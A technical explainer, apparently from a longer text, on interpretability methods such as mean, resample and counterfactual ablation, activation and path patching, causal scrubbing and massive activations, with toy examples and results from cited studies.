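Averaging over examples removes everything that distinguishes one sentence from another at a given position. This is a total ablation if we don't count position as information about the input. If performance drops, the model may have relied on the sentence's content, but the drop can't be due to lost information about position.

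Averaging over positions is only a partial ablation, because the replacement still depends on the current sentence. A model that uses only an overall property of the sentence, such as its topic, might do just as well with (4, 4) and (8, 8) as with the original values. Good performance would therefore show only that the model doesn't need the component's value to vary within a sentence, not that it doesn't use the component's content.

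Averaging over everything removes both kinds of information, but it can also disrupt the model in unrelated ways. Suppose a component always writes about 100 at the first of ten positions and about 1 at the other nine. The grand mean is then 10.9, far from the component's usual value at every position. Averaging only over examples keeps the values near 100 and 1 in their usual places, so it is a safer test of whether the model uses the content.

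Averaging across examples, positions or time steps removes each activation's difference from the average, and sometimes that difference carries all the information. For example, a neuron might be +1 at "dog" and −1 at "man" in the sentences "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Its values at the two nouns are then (+1, −1) in the first sentence and (−1, +1) in the second, so they average 0 within each sentence and at each noun position across the two sentences. Averaging over positions normally keeps some information about which sentence the model received, but here it replaces all these values with 0 because the sentences differ only in word order.

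Averaging by position also relies on each position having the same role in every example, as it does when all the prompts come from one template. In ordinary text the fourth token can be anything, so the average there contains little information beyond the position itself.

### Leaks through the average

Even a well-chosen average can accidentally retain information about the example being tested. This can happen when researchers average over the test batch, which is convenient because its activations are already in memory. In a batch of $B$ examples, the tested example contributes to the average with weight $1/B$. If $B$ is 1, the average equals the original value, and the ablation does nothing.

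The leak shrinks slowly as the batch grows. The earlier two-valued neuron is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. In random batches of 3, the sign of its batch average matches a given example's class 75% of the time, compared with about 60% in batches of 15 and about 54% in batches of 101. A later component that responds to the sign could therefore predict the class better than chance, even though the ablation should have removed all information about the class.

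Larger batches don't help if the examples in a batch share a class. If a researcher takes batches in order from a file sorted by class, the average will be +1 for some batches and −1 for others, so it reveals the class perfectly. Other shared properties can leak in the same way. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on batches in which every sequence has the same length. The paper doesn't use batch averages, but an average over one of these batches could reveal the length.

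Leaving the test example out of its own average can make the average leak more information about that example's class. If an activation is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, the values in a batch with equal numbers of both add up to 0. The remaining values therefore add up to −1 when the omitted example is +1, and to +1 when it is −1. Their average always has the opposite sign to the omitted example, so it identifies the class every time.

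Researchers can fix this by calculating the averages once, on separate examples with a suitable mix of classes, and substituting the same values in every test example. They should also use separate data to choose which components to ablate, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does by finding circuits on 1,000 prompts and testing ablations on 200 others.

Averaging over a whole sequence causes a different leak, because it gives early positions information from later ones, which they can't attend to in a model like GPT-2. In the example with two sentences, averaging over positions changes the first value of sentence 1 from 2 to 4, and the increase comes entirely from the second position. If the model must predict the second token at the first position, the replacement may contain part of the answer. The ablation could then seem harmless or even improve the model's predictions.

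A running average avoids this by using only the positions so far, which gives (2, 4) for sentence 1 and (4, 8) for sentence 2. But it leaves the first position unchanged and averages over few values at the early positions. An average over the whole text is safe if the researcher scores only an answer that comes after that text, because the model could already use all of it when answering. The same problem can occur across time steps. If we average a recurrent network's state over 32 steps and insert the result at step 1, we may be giving the network an answer that it normally needs all 32 steps to work out.

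Per-position averages can leak information about individual prompts when prompts differ in length. Suppose 99 of 100 prompts have at most 20 tokens and one has 25. The averages at positions 21 to 25 are the activations of that longest prompt. If it is in the test set, the ablation leaves those activations unchanged. If the test set contains a different long prompt, the ablation inserts values from a single unrelated text, which can add false information, as resample ablation does.

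To prevent this, researchers can require a minimum number of prompts at each position. They can then cut prompts off after the last position that meets the minimum, or use one average for all later positions. They also need to leave out padding, the filler that makes short prompts as long as the others in a batch. Averages at late positions will still come only from long prompts, and will lean towards one class if most long prompts belong to it. It is therefore better to balance the classes at each length or use prompts of equal length.

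### Replacing attention patterns with their averages

A researcher can also average a head's attention pattern and leave alone the information that the head moves. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, did this to test how much language models depend on choosing where to attend according to the input. Let $A_i^h$ be the attention pattern of head $h$ on text $i$. They replaced it with the average over a set of texts $D$:

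$$C^h = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|} A_i^h$$

This replacement removes only the attention pattern's dependence on the input. The head now combines positions with the same weights for every text, but it still combines information from the current text, so the words continue to influence one another.

Hassid and colleagues tested two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, three families of models that fill in missing words. The six tasks included judging whether a sentence is grammatical and finding the names of people and places. They computed the averages from each task's training texts, ignoring padding, and measured the scores on separate validation texts, which avoids the batch leak. To make positions comparable, they moved the special token that normally ends a text to the last available position, and in two-sentence tasks they put the separator in the middle.

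Replacing every attention pattern with its average lowered scores by an average of only 8% relative to the original scores. Replacing half of the patterns usually did little harm and sometimes improved the scores, though the researchers chose the heads that seemed to depend least on the input. Models with better original scores lost more.

The 8% average conceals large differences between tasks. These are some of the scores for the smaller RoBERTa, along with those for cruder constants:

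| Attention pattern | Grammaticality | Names | Sentiment | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Average over texts | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Fixed weights that fall with distance | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Each token attends only to itself | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Zero | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Zeroing the attention patterns lowered the score for finding names by 0.35, while replacing them with their averages lowered it by 0.03. Most of the damage from zeroing therefore came from losing the part of the pattern that a constant can replace. In about 90% of the average patterns, tokens attended mostly to themselves or their neighbours, and in about 40%, most of the weight went to the special start and end tokens. These tendencies depend on position, so averaging over texts preserves them.

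The model lost a third of its score on the grammaticality task, which suggests that this task depends more on adapting attention to the sentence. The paraphrase task is a poor test, since even zeroing every attention pattern barely changed the model's score. Hassid and colleagues note that some models with constant attention scored close to what always choosing the more common answer would achieve on the paraphrase task.

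The averages don't seem to depend much on the texts that produced them. Averages from a task about whether one sentence follows from another worked almost as well on the other tasks as those tasks' own averages. No score for the smaller RoBERTa changed by more than 0.01. The averages therefore probably didn't preserve performance by encoding something specific to each task.

The experiment also included patterns that were the same for every text but optimised on the task's labels. Optimisation raised the grammaticality score only from 0.31 to 0.34 when it started from the averages, and left it at 0.08 when it started from the weights that fall with distance. The second search clearly missed a much better constant pattern, which can also happen with the search in optimal ablation.

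The study's main weakness is that Hassid and colleagues trained a new classifier for each version of the attention patterns, while keeping the language model's weights fixed. Each classifier could learn to use whatever information the altered model still provided. The 8% drop is therefore evidence that information needed for the tasks remains available without input-dependent attention, but not that the intact model makes little use of such attention.

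Constant attention works less well for filling in missing words, the task on which these models were originally trained. The average loss was around 2 for the intact models, and averaging all the patterns raised it by 1 to 1.5. Hassid and colleagues suggest that the models are too specialised in this task to adapt to the change. In support, they point to ELECTRA, a similar model trained to spot replaced words, whose loss rose by only 0.44. But ELECTRA's loss was 3.51 to begin with, so its performance may have had less room to fall. Another explanation is that predicting a particular word requires attention that adapts to the text, while several of the other tasks can be done fairly well without it.

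More recently, Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026), in *One Model, Two Roles*, studied small recurrent transformers that solve Sudokus and mazes. These networks have two states, $z_L$ and $z_H$, which the same weights update in turn. Every update receives both states, but only the updates to $z_L$ also receive the puzzle. The network's answer comes from $z_H$. When the researchers made every head attend equally to all positions during updates to $z_L$, the share of Sudokus solved fell from 55.2% to 0.0%, and the share of mazes from 71.0% to 0.1%. When they made the same change to all updates to $z_H$ except the last in each cycle, the networks still solved 36.9% of Sudokus and 67.3% of mazes.

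This doesn't contradict the 2022 results, because equal attention removes the position effect as well as the dependence on the input, while average attention removes only the dependence on the input. A Sudoku cell always has the same row, column and box, so an average pattern could still direct attention to them. The collapse therefore doesn't show that the network needs to adapt its attention to each puzzle, since it may only need to attend to the same places on the grid every time.

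Shen and colleagues tested whether these places matter by letting each cell attend to only some of the others while the network updated $z_L$. On Sudoku, the network filled in 64.2% of cells correctly when each cell could attend to the 20 cells in its row, column or box, and 51.1% when it could attend to 20 random cells (p = 0.053). On mazes, the figures were 93.8% with nearby cells and 84.6% with the same number of random ones, a clearly significant difference. Both restrictions fix in advance which cells are available, so the gap reflects the layout of the grid.

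### Holding a state at an earlier value

Freezing a recurrent state can mean replacing it with an average or holding it at an earlier value. Suppose the two positions in the toy example are two time steps. The state then goes from 2 to 6 on one input and from 4 to 12 on the other. Averaging over time gives (4, 4) and (8, 8), while holding the state at its first value gives (2, 2) and (4, 4). Both replacements stop the state from changing over time, but a later component can still distinguish the inputs.

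A frozen state keeps everything the network had stored there by the time of the freeze, including all four parts of the activation at that step, and lacks only the changes from later updates. If performance collapses, the network relied on the state continuing to change, but this doesn't show that it relied on the information the state held. To test that, we could instead replace the state at each step with its average over inputs at that step, which gives (3, 9) in the toy example. The state would then change over time as usual but carry no information about the current input.

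However, a frozen state contains no information about the input if it starts at the same value for every input and a researcher freezes it before the first update. This seems to have happened in a second experiment by Shen and colleagues, who froze one of the two states while the network continued to update the other. Freezing either state reduced accuracy to 0% on both tasks, from 55.1% on Sudoku and 71.0% on mazes.

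Shen and colleagues do not say at which step the freeze began, but their measurements give a strong clue. After every update, they read an answer from the unfrozen state and counted the cells that had changed since the previous answer. When they froze $z_L$, the answers read from $z_H$ had a total of 243.0, 162.0 and 2,349.0 cell changes per Sudoku in three separately trained networks. These totals are exactly 3, 2 and 29 times the 81 cells in a Sudoku. For mazes, which have 900 cells, the totals were 3,600.0, 900.0 and 2,700.0. Each figure is an average over 1,000 puzzles, so the exact multiples are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

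Totals that are multiples of 81 or 900 are what we would expect if $z_L$ had stayed at its initial value. Each state starts as the same fixed vector in every cell of every puzzle, and only the updates to $z_L$ receive the puzzle. With $z_L$ frozen from the start, $z_H$ has no information that distinguishes one cell or puzzle from another, so all the cells have to change together. In a variant where the updates to $z_H$ also receive the puzzle, the totals were not multiples of 81 or 900.

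If this is right, the 0% accuracy follows from the network's architecture, because freezing $z_L$ prevents the puzzle from affecting the answer. Freezing $z_H$ from the start would guarantee failure even more directly, because the network reads its answer from $z_H$ and would give the same answer to every puzzle. Neither result shows what a trained network does with the information in these states.

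The changes in $z_L$ when $z_H$ is frozen are more useful, because $z_L$ still receives the puzzle. On Sudoku, the average total fell from 1,258.2 changes to 239.5, with decreases in all three networks. On mazes, it rose from 1,345.8 to 5,277.1, with increases in all three, though one network accounted for most of the rise. These results support Shen and colleagues' conclusion that the two states depend on each other. They don't show that $z_L$ uses the information in $z_H$, because a $z_H$ that never changes is also abnormal. Shen and colleagues describe the freeze as a stress test outside the network's normal conditions. Replacing $z_H$ at each step with its average over other puzzles, or with its value on one other puzzle, would test its content better.

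### Freezing a state that already contains the answer

Zhou and colleagues froze internal states that did contain the relevant information. They used a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly. Each input describes a machine with 4, 6 or 8 possible states and then lists 32 actions. A table in the input specifies how each action changes the machine's state and which of two outputs it produces. After each action, the model has to name the new state and the output. The answer at position $k$ normally becomes correct at about loop $k$, as if the model carried out one action per loop.

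The experiment froze each position as soon as its answer appeared, by saving the vector at position $k$ after loop $k$ and restoring it after every later loop. Positions whose answers had not yet appeared continued to update. Some networks save computation in a similar way, by copying a position's state forward once it seems finished. In this experiment, freezing reduced accuracy on the last action from 100% to 4.1% in models trained on one random position per example, and to 6.3% in models trained with a varying number of loops.

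When Zhou and colleagues recorded each position's answer at loop $k$ and let the model continue normally, nearly all of the recorded answers were already correct. The final accuracy with freezing was 4.1%, which is lower than random guessing among a machine's own states and outputs would give (between 6.25% for machines with 8 states and 12.5% for machines with 4). This suggests that the frozen vectors pushed later positions toward wrong answers rather than just lacking information, although the model may also have been naming states that the machine doesn't have.

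Positions 1 and 2 stayed correct, and position 3 was the first to fail. At loop 3, position 3 uses the vectors that positions 1 to 3 had after loop 2. Only position 1's vector differs from a normal run, because it is still the one from loop 1. That vector gives the correct answer for position 1, but in six models trained only on the last action, using it lowered accuracy at position 3 to 68%.

Another of their experiments suggests that the model did not need the content of position 1. In ten models trained in the same way, they overwrote the earliest positions at a single loop $l$ with vectors from a run on a different input. Overwriting the positions before $l$ was mostly harmless. In 309 of 310 cases, the damage began only when they also overwrote position $l$, whose answer had just appeared. So at loop 2, position 1 could apparently hold a vector from the wrong input if it came from the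 current loop, but not a vector from the right input that was one loop old. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different test inputs and measures of damage.

A likely explanation is that the vectors also track time or order, since the model has no separate marker for position or loop number. Zhou and colleagues point out that later positions may use the changing vectors to find the position just before them, which freezing would disrupt. For example, a stale vector at position 1 might look like the newest result. They don't claim to have identified the mechanism, and they say the experiments do not show a loss of information.

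The four-part split suggests a way to test this explanation. A researcher could add to the held vector the average change at that position since the freeze, calculated over many other inputs. In the toy example, the average over inputs rises from 3 to 9, so the held values of 2 and 4 would become 8 and 10 at the second step. If this restored performance, the freeze had removed a time signal common to all inputs. If it didn't, the model might need updates that depend on the input, or it might represent time in a way that addition can't reproduce.

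Waiting a few loops before freezing each position removed most or all of the damage. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in a maze-solving network when they froze each pixel after its answer last changed. Other researchers had trained that network to keep its answer once it had found one.

| Delay before freezing | Accuracy, trained on random positions | Accuracy, trained with varying loops | Mazes solved, out of 32 |
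|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 6.3% | 0 |
| 1 loop | 80.2% | 20.2% | 3 |
| 2 loops | 99.8% | 87.2% | 28 |
| 4 loops | 100% | 99.8% | 32 |

The averages for a delay of one loop combine models with very different results. Of the three trained on random positions, one was unaffected, while the others scored 82.8% and 57.8%. The maze result comes from a single network and only 32 small mazes. On 32 larger mazes, outside its training range, the network solved 19 when intact and 18 with a delay of four steps.

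Zhou and colleagues call a state reusable if later positions stay correct after it is frozen, and they conclude that a state becomes reusable two to four loops after its answer appears. But later positions may also stay correct because, after four loops, they no longer need anything from the frozen state. The overwriting experiment makes this plausible, at least for the models trained only on the last action, since most earlier positions could hold vectors from the wrong input without doing harm. A freeze cannot show whether later positions can still use a state or have stopped using it, because the frozen vector keeps its content in both cases. Replacing the vector with its average over other inputs at the same loop would remove the content and keep the timing. If the model still got the last action right, it no longer needed the information at that position.

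## Copying an activation from another input

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value on another chosen input, usually one that differs in a single respect. If the model uses the information in that activation, its answer should change in a way that researchers can predict. Freezing the activation or replacing it with an average instead shows what happens when the component stops tracking the current input in the usual way.

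### Patching with one name changed

GPT-2 completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". If we change the second "John" to "Mary", the right answer becomes "John". To test one attention head with this pair, we run the model three times:

1. Run the first sentence, and record the head's output and the scores of the two names.
2. Run the second sentence, and record the scores of the two names.
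3. Run the second sentence again, but replace the head's output with the one from the first sentence.

In the earlier notation, the third run computes $M_A(x, A(x'))$, where $x$ is the second sentence and $x'$ is the first.

The measure of interest is the gap between the two answers, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose the gap is +3 on the first sentence, −3 on the second and +1.5 in the patched run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, scale such results so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it moved the gap all the way:

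$$\frac{\text{gap}_{\text{patched}} - \text{gap}_{\text{second}}}{\text{gap}_{\text{first}} - \text{gap}_{\text{second}}} = \frac{1.5 - (-3)}{3 - (-3)} = 0.75$$

They applied this to GPT-2's S-Inhibition heads, which largely determine the name that the later "name mover" heads copy into the answer. Patching the S-Inhibition heads together gave a score of 1.04, so these heads carried essentially all of the difference between the two sentences.

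The result depended on the second run using an ordinary input. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the repeated name instead of swapping it, patching the same heads gave a score of only 0.49. On normal sentences, the name movers gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. With noise, they split their attention almost evenly between the correct name (0.26) and the other one (0.21), and patching the S-Inhibition heads did not correct this. This is probably because the noise also disrupted other inputs to the name movers, though the evidence is tentative.

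### Restoring and corrupting

The clean input is usually the one that produces the behaviour researchers want to explain, and the corrupted input is an altered version of it. In denoising, researchers copy an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and see whether the clean answer returns. In noising, they copy an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run and see whether the clean answer disappears. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that denoising tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

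The two tests can disagree. Suppose components A and B both feed a later component, and we patch only A:

| The later component needs | Clean A in the corrupted run | Corrupted A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | Answer stays wrong | Answer becomes wrong |
| Either A or B | Answer becomes right | Answer stays right |

A is necessary but not sufficient in the first row, and sufficient but not necessary in the second. A null result in one direction therefore doesn't show that the component lacks relevant information. In the first row, A holds information the model needs but cannot restore the answer without B. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, describes an unchanged output after denoising as a sign that the information was somewhere else, which is incorrect in this case.

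Finding that an activation is sufficient to restore an answer also reveals little about where the model worked that answer out. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the head alone does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its clean value already reflects the earlier processing of both words. For the same reason, copying the whole residual stream at the last layer and position would always restore the answer.

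The difference between the two directions disappears for some sets of prompts. In the pair about flowers, neither sentence is more corrupted than the other, so copying from the first into the second is denoising if we call the first clean and noising if we call the second clean. If a set of prompts includes every such pair in both orders, the average scores for the two directions must be equal. To test sufficiency and necessity separately, researchers need to keep the two orders separate or use a corrupted prompt that lacks something the clean one has, such as a repeated name.

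### Isolating one route

When we patch a component, the output of every later component that reads from it can change. Path patching restricts the change to one route, so it can show whether one component affects another directly or through other components.

Suppose component A writes +1 on the clean input and −1 on the corrupted one, and component B copies A. In one network, the gap between the answers is 3B, so A affects it only through B. In another, the gap is A + 2B, so A affects it both directly and through B. Ordinary patching of A in the clean run can't distinguish the two networks, because it moves the gap from +3 to −3 in both. Path patching can distinguish them by holding B at its clean value of +1 while patching A. The gap then stays at +3 in the first network and falls to −1 + 2 = +1 in the second.

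*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the original study of the task with John and Mary, measured how an attention head directly affects a later component, the receiver. The researchers first recorded activations on both inputs. They then ran the clean input with the head's output replaced by its output on the corrupted input, while freezing all the other attention heads at their clean values. This gave the value the receiver would have if only that head had changed. Finally, they ran the clean input again with the receiver set to that value and let everything after it respond normally. MLPs and normalisation could respond in the first patched run, so a "direct" effect here means one that doesn't pass through another attention head.

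*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) developed the method into a general way of stating and testing claims about which parts of a network produce a behaviour. The computation required limits how far researchers can take it, because the number of complete routes from input to output grows exponentially with the number of layers, as Miller and colleagues point out. A side effect of freezing is that the frozen heads keep their old values while the component they would normally respond to has a new one.

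### Why a predicted answer is better evidence than a collapse

When an ablation makes a model fail, lost information is only one of several explanations. Patching can rule out many of the others because we can predict the specific new answer it should produce. Suppose we copy an activation from "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and the model answers "Paris". General damage is an unlikely cause, because the model could output any of tens of thousands of tokens, and damage would have no particular tendency to produce the city that matches the other prompt.

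This argument works only if the model gives the new answer. The gap between two logits can change a lot even when it doesn't. In the flowers example, the gap was −3 before patching. If patching destroyed all the information about which name to choose, the names would be tied, giving a gap of 0 and a score of 0.5. The patch would seem to have restored half of the behaviour without supplying any information. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this problem and recommend checking each answer's score separately as well. If the patch carried the information, the probability of "Mary" should rise substantially, whereas general damage would mainly lower the probability of "John".

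For the same reason, a noising experiment that only makes the clean answer disappear is little better as evidence than an ordinary ablation. The evidence is stronger when the other input's answer replaces the clean one.

The test is also weaker when only two answers are plausible, such as "he" and "she", because any disturbance that flips the model's choice will produce the predicted answer. A better test would use several source prompts with different answers, such as prompts about the Louvre, the Kremlin and the Brandenburg Gate, and patch the same component from each. If the model then answers "Paris", "Moscow" and "Berlin", it must be getting information about the landmark from the copied activation, since nothing else differs between the patched runs. A source prompt about the Pantheon in Rome should leave the original answer, "Rome", unchanged.

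### When the copied value misleads the model

Copying an activation from another input can give good evidence that a model uses some information, but it is a poor measure of how much the model depends on it. The copied value supports a particular wrong answer, so it can harm performance more than removing the information would.

Suppose the right answer leads by 1.5, and one component contributes +1 to that lead. On inputs where the other answer is right, the component contributes −1. Replacing its output with the average, 0, reduces the lead to 0.5, so the model still answers correctly. Copying its output from an input where the other answer is right reduces the lead to −0.5, so the model answers incorrectly. If every question were like this one, accuracy would stay at 100% with averages and fall to 0% with copied values.

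In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) compared copied values with means and zeros as replacements for activations in the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Their tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons that appeared to support it most, and ablated them while the model did a different task from either the same domain or another one. For counterfactual ablation, they copied values from a slightly altered problem with a different answer, such as 86 + 16 in place of 86 + 15.

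The table gives the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, when the neurons came from another task in the same domain:

| Domain | Copied value | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Copied values did about three to eight times as much damage as mean values. Han and colleagues attribute this to the copied values being "actively misleading" instead of just uninformative. For formal reasoning, a researcher who used only copied values might conclude that about 33 points of accuracy depend on these neurons, although replacing their activations with means lowers accuracy by only 8 points.

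The way the neurons were chosen probably explains some of the difference. The study ranked them by attribution patching, a quick estimate of how the output would change if each neuron took its value from the altered problem. The estimate multiplies the difference between the neuron's two values by the sensitivity of the output to that neuron. It therefore favours neurons for which copying does the most harm, and a ranking based on mean ablation might have chosen others.

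The main finding, that neurons matter more for tasks in their own domain, held under every replacement method, although one of the comparisons for social reasoning was not statistically significant with copied values. Ablating neurons from a different domain lowered accuracy by at most 3.7 points with copied values and at most 1.3 points with means or zeros. Counterfactual ablation therefore seems more reliable here for identifying which neurons matter to which tasks than for measuring how much accuracy depends on them.

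The exaggeration should be smaller if the copied value doesn't favour a wrong answer. Li and Janson tested this kind of replacement in GPT-2 by copying values from sentences with three unrelated names, which give no reason to prefer John over Mary. For the median component, the best constant did 88.9% as much damage as the copied value. The two studies differ in model, components and measure of damage, so we can't compare their numbers directly. But we would expect this contrast if the source input determines how misleading a copied value is.

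### What the copied value keeps

Copying can also understate a component's importance. Li and Janson classify counterfactual ablation as only a partial ablation, because the source input depends on the current input and the copied value can retain whatever the two inputs share. Both sentences about flowers mention John and Mary. A component that stores only these names, and not who bought the flowers, would have much the same value in both, so patching it would change almost nothing, even though the model could not answer without the names.

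Researchers can choose what information to test for by choosing how the two inputs differ. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" tests for information about the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the prompt tests for information about the language. Researchers could also patch between two prompts about the Colosseum, one completed by its city and the other by its country, to find what determines which fact the model retrieves.

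The components a study finds can depend on how the input is altered. In the task with John and Mary, when Zhang and Nanda replaced the repeated name, patching single heads identified only one of the three main name mover heads. When they instead replaced the two names in the opening clause with random ones, almost every version of the method found all three. The missed heads were part of the mechanism in both cases, so a researcher who tried only the first alteration would have underestimated their role.

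### Testing a hypothesis by resampling

When a copied activation retains what two inputs have in common, researchers can use it to test what information a component needs to carry. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this systematically. The researcher hypothesizes what each part of the network computes, and therefore which inputs should be interchangeable at each component. For example, if a component only needs to indicate whether a number is positive, its activation on 3 should work just as well as its activation on 8. The researcher then replaces the component's activation with its activation on a random input that should be interchangeable under the hypothesis. A drop in performance counts against the hypothesis, because the component must have carried something useful that the hypothesis left out.

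Activations can also be copied into several components at once, as in the circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". The hypothesis is that the attention head needs to carry only the first word, and the direct route from the second word to the neuron needs to carry only the second. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest taking the head's output from a prompt that starts with "Nobel", such as "Nobel laureate", and the direct route's value from a prompt that ends with "Peace", such as "World Peace". If the hypothesis is right, the model should still answer "Prize", although neither source prompt would normally produce that answer.

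Ordinary resample ablation, which draws from all inputs, tests whether the model depends on anything in the component that is specific to the current input, while causal scrubbing tests whether it depends on anything beyond the information named in the hypothesis. Suppose a component's value is the number in the input, such as 3 or 8, and the hypothesis names only the number's sign. If the value is resampled among positive numbers, a later component that uses only the sign will work equally well, but one that adds 1 to the number will usually give the wrong answer.

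Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. A hypothesis that treats no two different inputs as interchangeable will always pass, because every activation keeps its own value. A false hypothesis can also pass if the model doesn't use the component, because swapping its values then has no effect. To show that the model uses the sign, we would also need to swap values between positive and negative numbers and see the answer change accordingly. Failing doesn't prove a hypothesis false, though, because the resampled values may together disrupt the network for other reasons.

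Chan and colleagues' method follows each route through the network separately, so a component that feeds several routes may receive a different replacement activation on each. This makes the test strict, but Miller and colleagues note that it is often impractical because there are so many routes.

### Dormant pathways

Patching a subspace means copying only some directions of an activation and leaving the rest unchanged. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that such a patch can produce the predicted answer through a parallel pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs. The argument for patching therefore can't assume, as it has so far, that a patch that produces the predicted answer works through the mechanism the model normally uses.

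For example, suppose an activation has two entries, $u$ and $w$. The entry $u$ is +1 when the right answer is "he" and −1 when it is "she", but no later component uses it. The entry $w$ is 0 on every normal input, but a later component adds $5w$ to the gap between "he" and "she". The rest of the network computes the answer independently and adds +3 or −3 to the gap.

We run a "she" input, whose activation is (−1, 0), and patch the diagonal direction from a "he" input, whose activation is (1, 0). This copies the sum $u + w$ from the "he" input and keeps the difference $u - w$ from the "she" input. The new sum is 1 and the difference is −1, so the patched activation is (0, 1). This activates the dormant entry, and the gap changes from −3 to −3 + 5 = +2. The model answers "he", as predicted, although it normally uses neither entry to choose a pronoun. Copying both entries would have given (1,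 0) and left the answer unchanged.

This matters most when an algorithm chooses the direction. Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that patching it produces the predicted answers as often as possible, and the training doesn't distinguish between normal and dormant pathways. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* tested the method by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' normal answers stayed the same. For three of the four kinds of planted pathway, 81–100% of the method's successes on a task with "he" and "she" depended mainly on the planted pathways. On a task about matching verbs to their subjects, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but between 47% and 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. The natural signal for that task is strong, which may explain why the search in GPT-2 rarely used the planted pathways.

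Planted pathways show that the problem can occur but not how often it does. In reply to Makelov, Lange and Nanda, Wu and colleagues disputed how common such cases are in practice, and the tests on unmodified models partly support them. For each successful patch, the researchers reran the model while keeping later neurons within the ranges they had on normal inputs with the same answer, and checked whether the patch still worked about as well. Successful patches that copied a whole activation never depended much on later neurons leaving their normal ranges. For the other standard methods, including ordinary distributed alignment search, at most 0.8% of successful patches did.

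The researchers also ran searches that could not use the direction along which activations varied most, or the one that the ordinary search had chosen. In Pythia-6.9B, these searches still produced the predicted answer in 24–33% of cases, depending on the task. None of the 2,232 successes relied heavily on neurons outside their normal ranges, which is evidence against a hidden pathway. The genuine signal may extend over more directions than the search had excluded. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of 154 successes from the same kind of search on the verb task did rely on such neurons, so those successes may be examples of the problem that Makelov, Lange and Nanda described.

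The test caught 80–94% of the cases in which a planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination of values was unusual. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore good evidence against the first kind of pathway on these tasks, but almost no evidence against the second.

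## Why performance can collapse when no information is lost

Researchers who overwrite part of a network and see a capability fail often reason as follows:

1. The replacement removes the information that the component carried about the input.
2. The replacement changes nothing else that the capability needs.
3. Performance collapses.
4. Therefore, the capability depended on the information in the component.

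The logic is sound, so the conclusion depends on the premises. A total ablation guarantees that the information is gone, and researchers can measure the collapse directly. The weak premise is that nothing else changed, which the experiment doesn't test.

Barez and colleagues use the usual definition of necessity: a component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, with ablation as the test. A component can meet this definition without carrying any information about the input, just as a radio needs its battery to play the news even though the news doesn't come from the battery.

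### A collapse caused by four near-constant values

In the language model LLaMA2-7B, a few values in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, define a massive activation as a value whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. A text produces at most four of them in LLaMA2-7B, always in the same two entries of the vector, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

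These values hardly depend on the input. Across 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, about 6% of its mean. A value of median size averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, more than its mean.

Sun and colleagues overwrote the massive activations in the layer where they first appear, using either zeros or averages over 100 texts, then ran the rest of the model normally. They measured accuracy on five sets of questions and perplexity on several collections of text, including WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a model that spread its probability evenly over 1,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 1,000.

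| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Three of the question sets offer two answers and the other two usually offer four, so guessing would score about 40% on average. Zeroing a handful of values therefore removed all of the models' ability on these tasks. Replacing the values with their means also removes their variation, but did practically no harm, so the collapse must come from losing the constant part. Someone who ran only the zeroing test might wrongly conclude that almost every capability depends on the information in those values.

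When Sun and colleagues zeroed median-sized values instead of the same number of massive activations, performance didn't drop. This comparison might mislead because it matches the number of values changed but not the size of the change. Zeroing moves a median-sized value by about 0.2 and a massive activation by hundreds or thousands.

LLaMA2-13B is the clearer of the two examples because its massive activations always occur at the first token, so their location gives later components no information about the text. In LLaMA2-7B, some occur at the first full stop or line break, so a constant written there still marks where that token is.

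### How near-constant values steer attention

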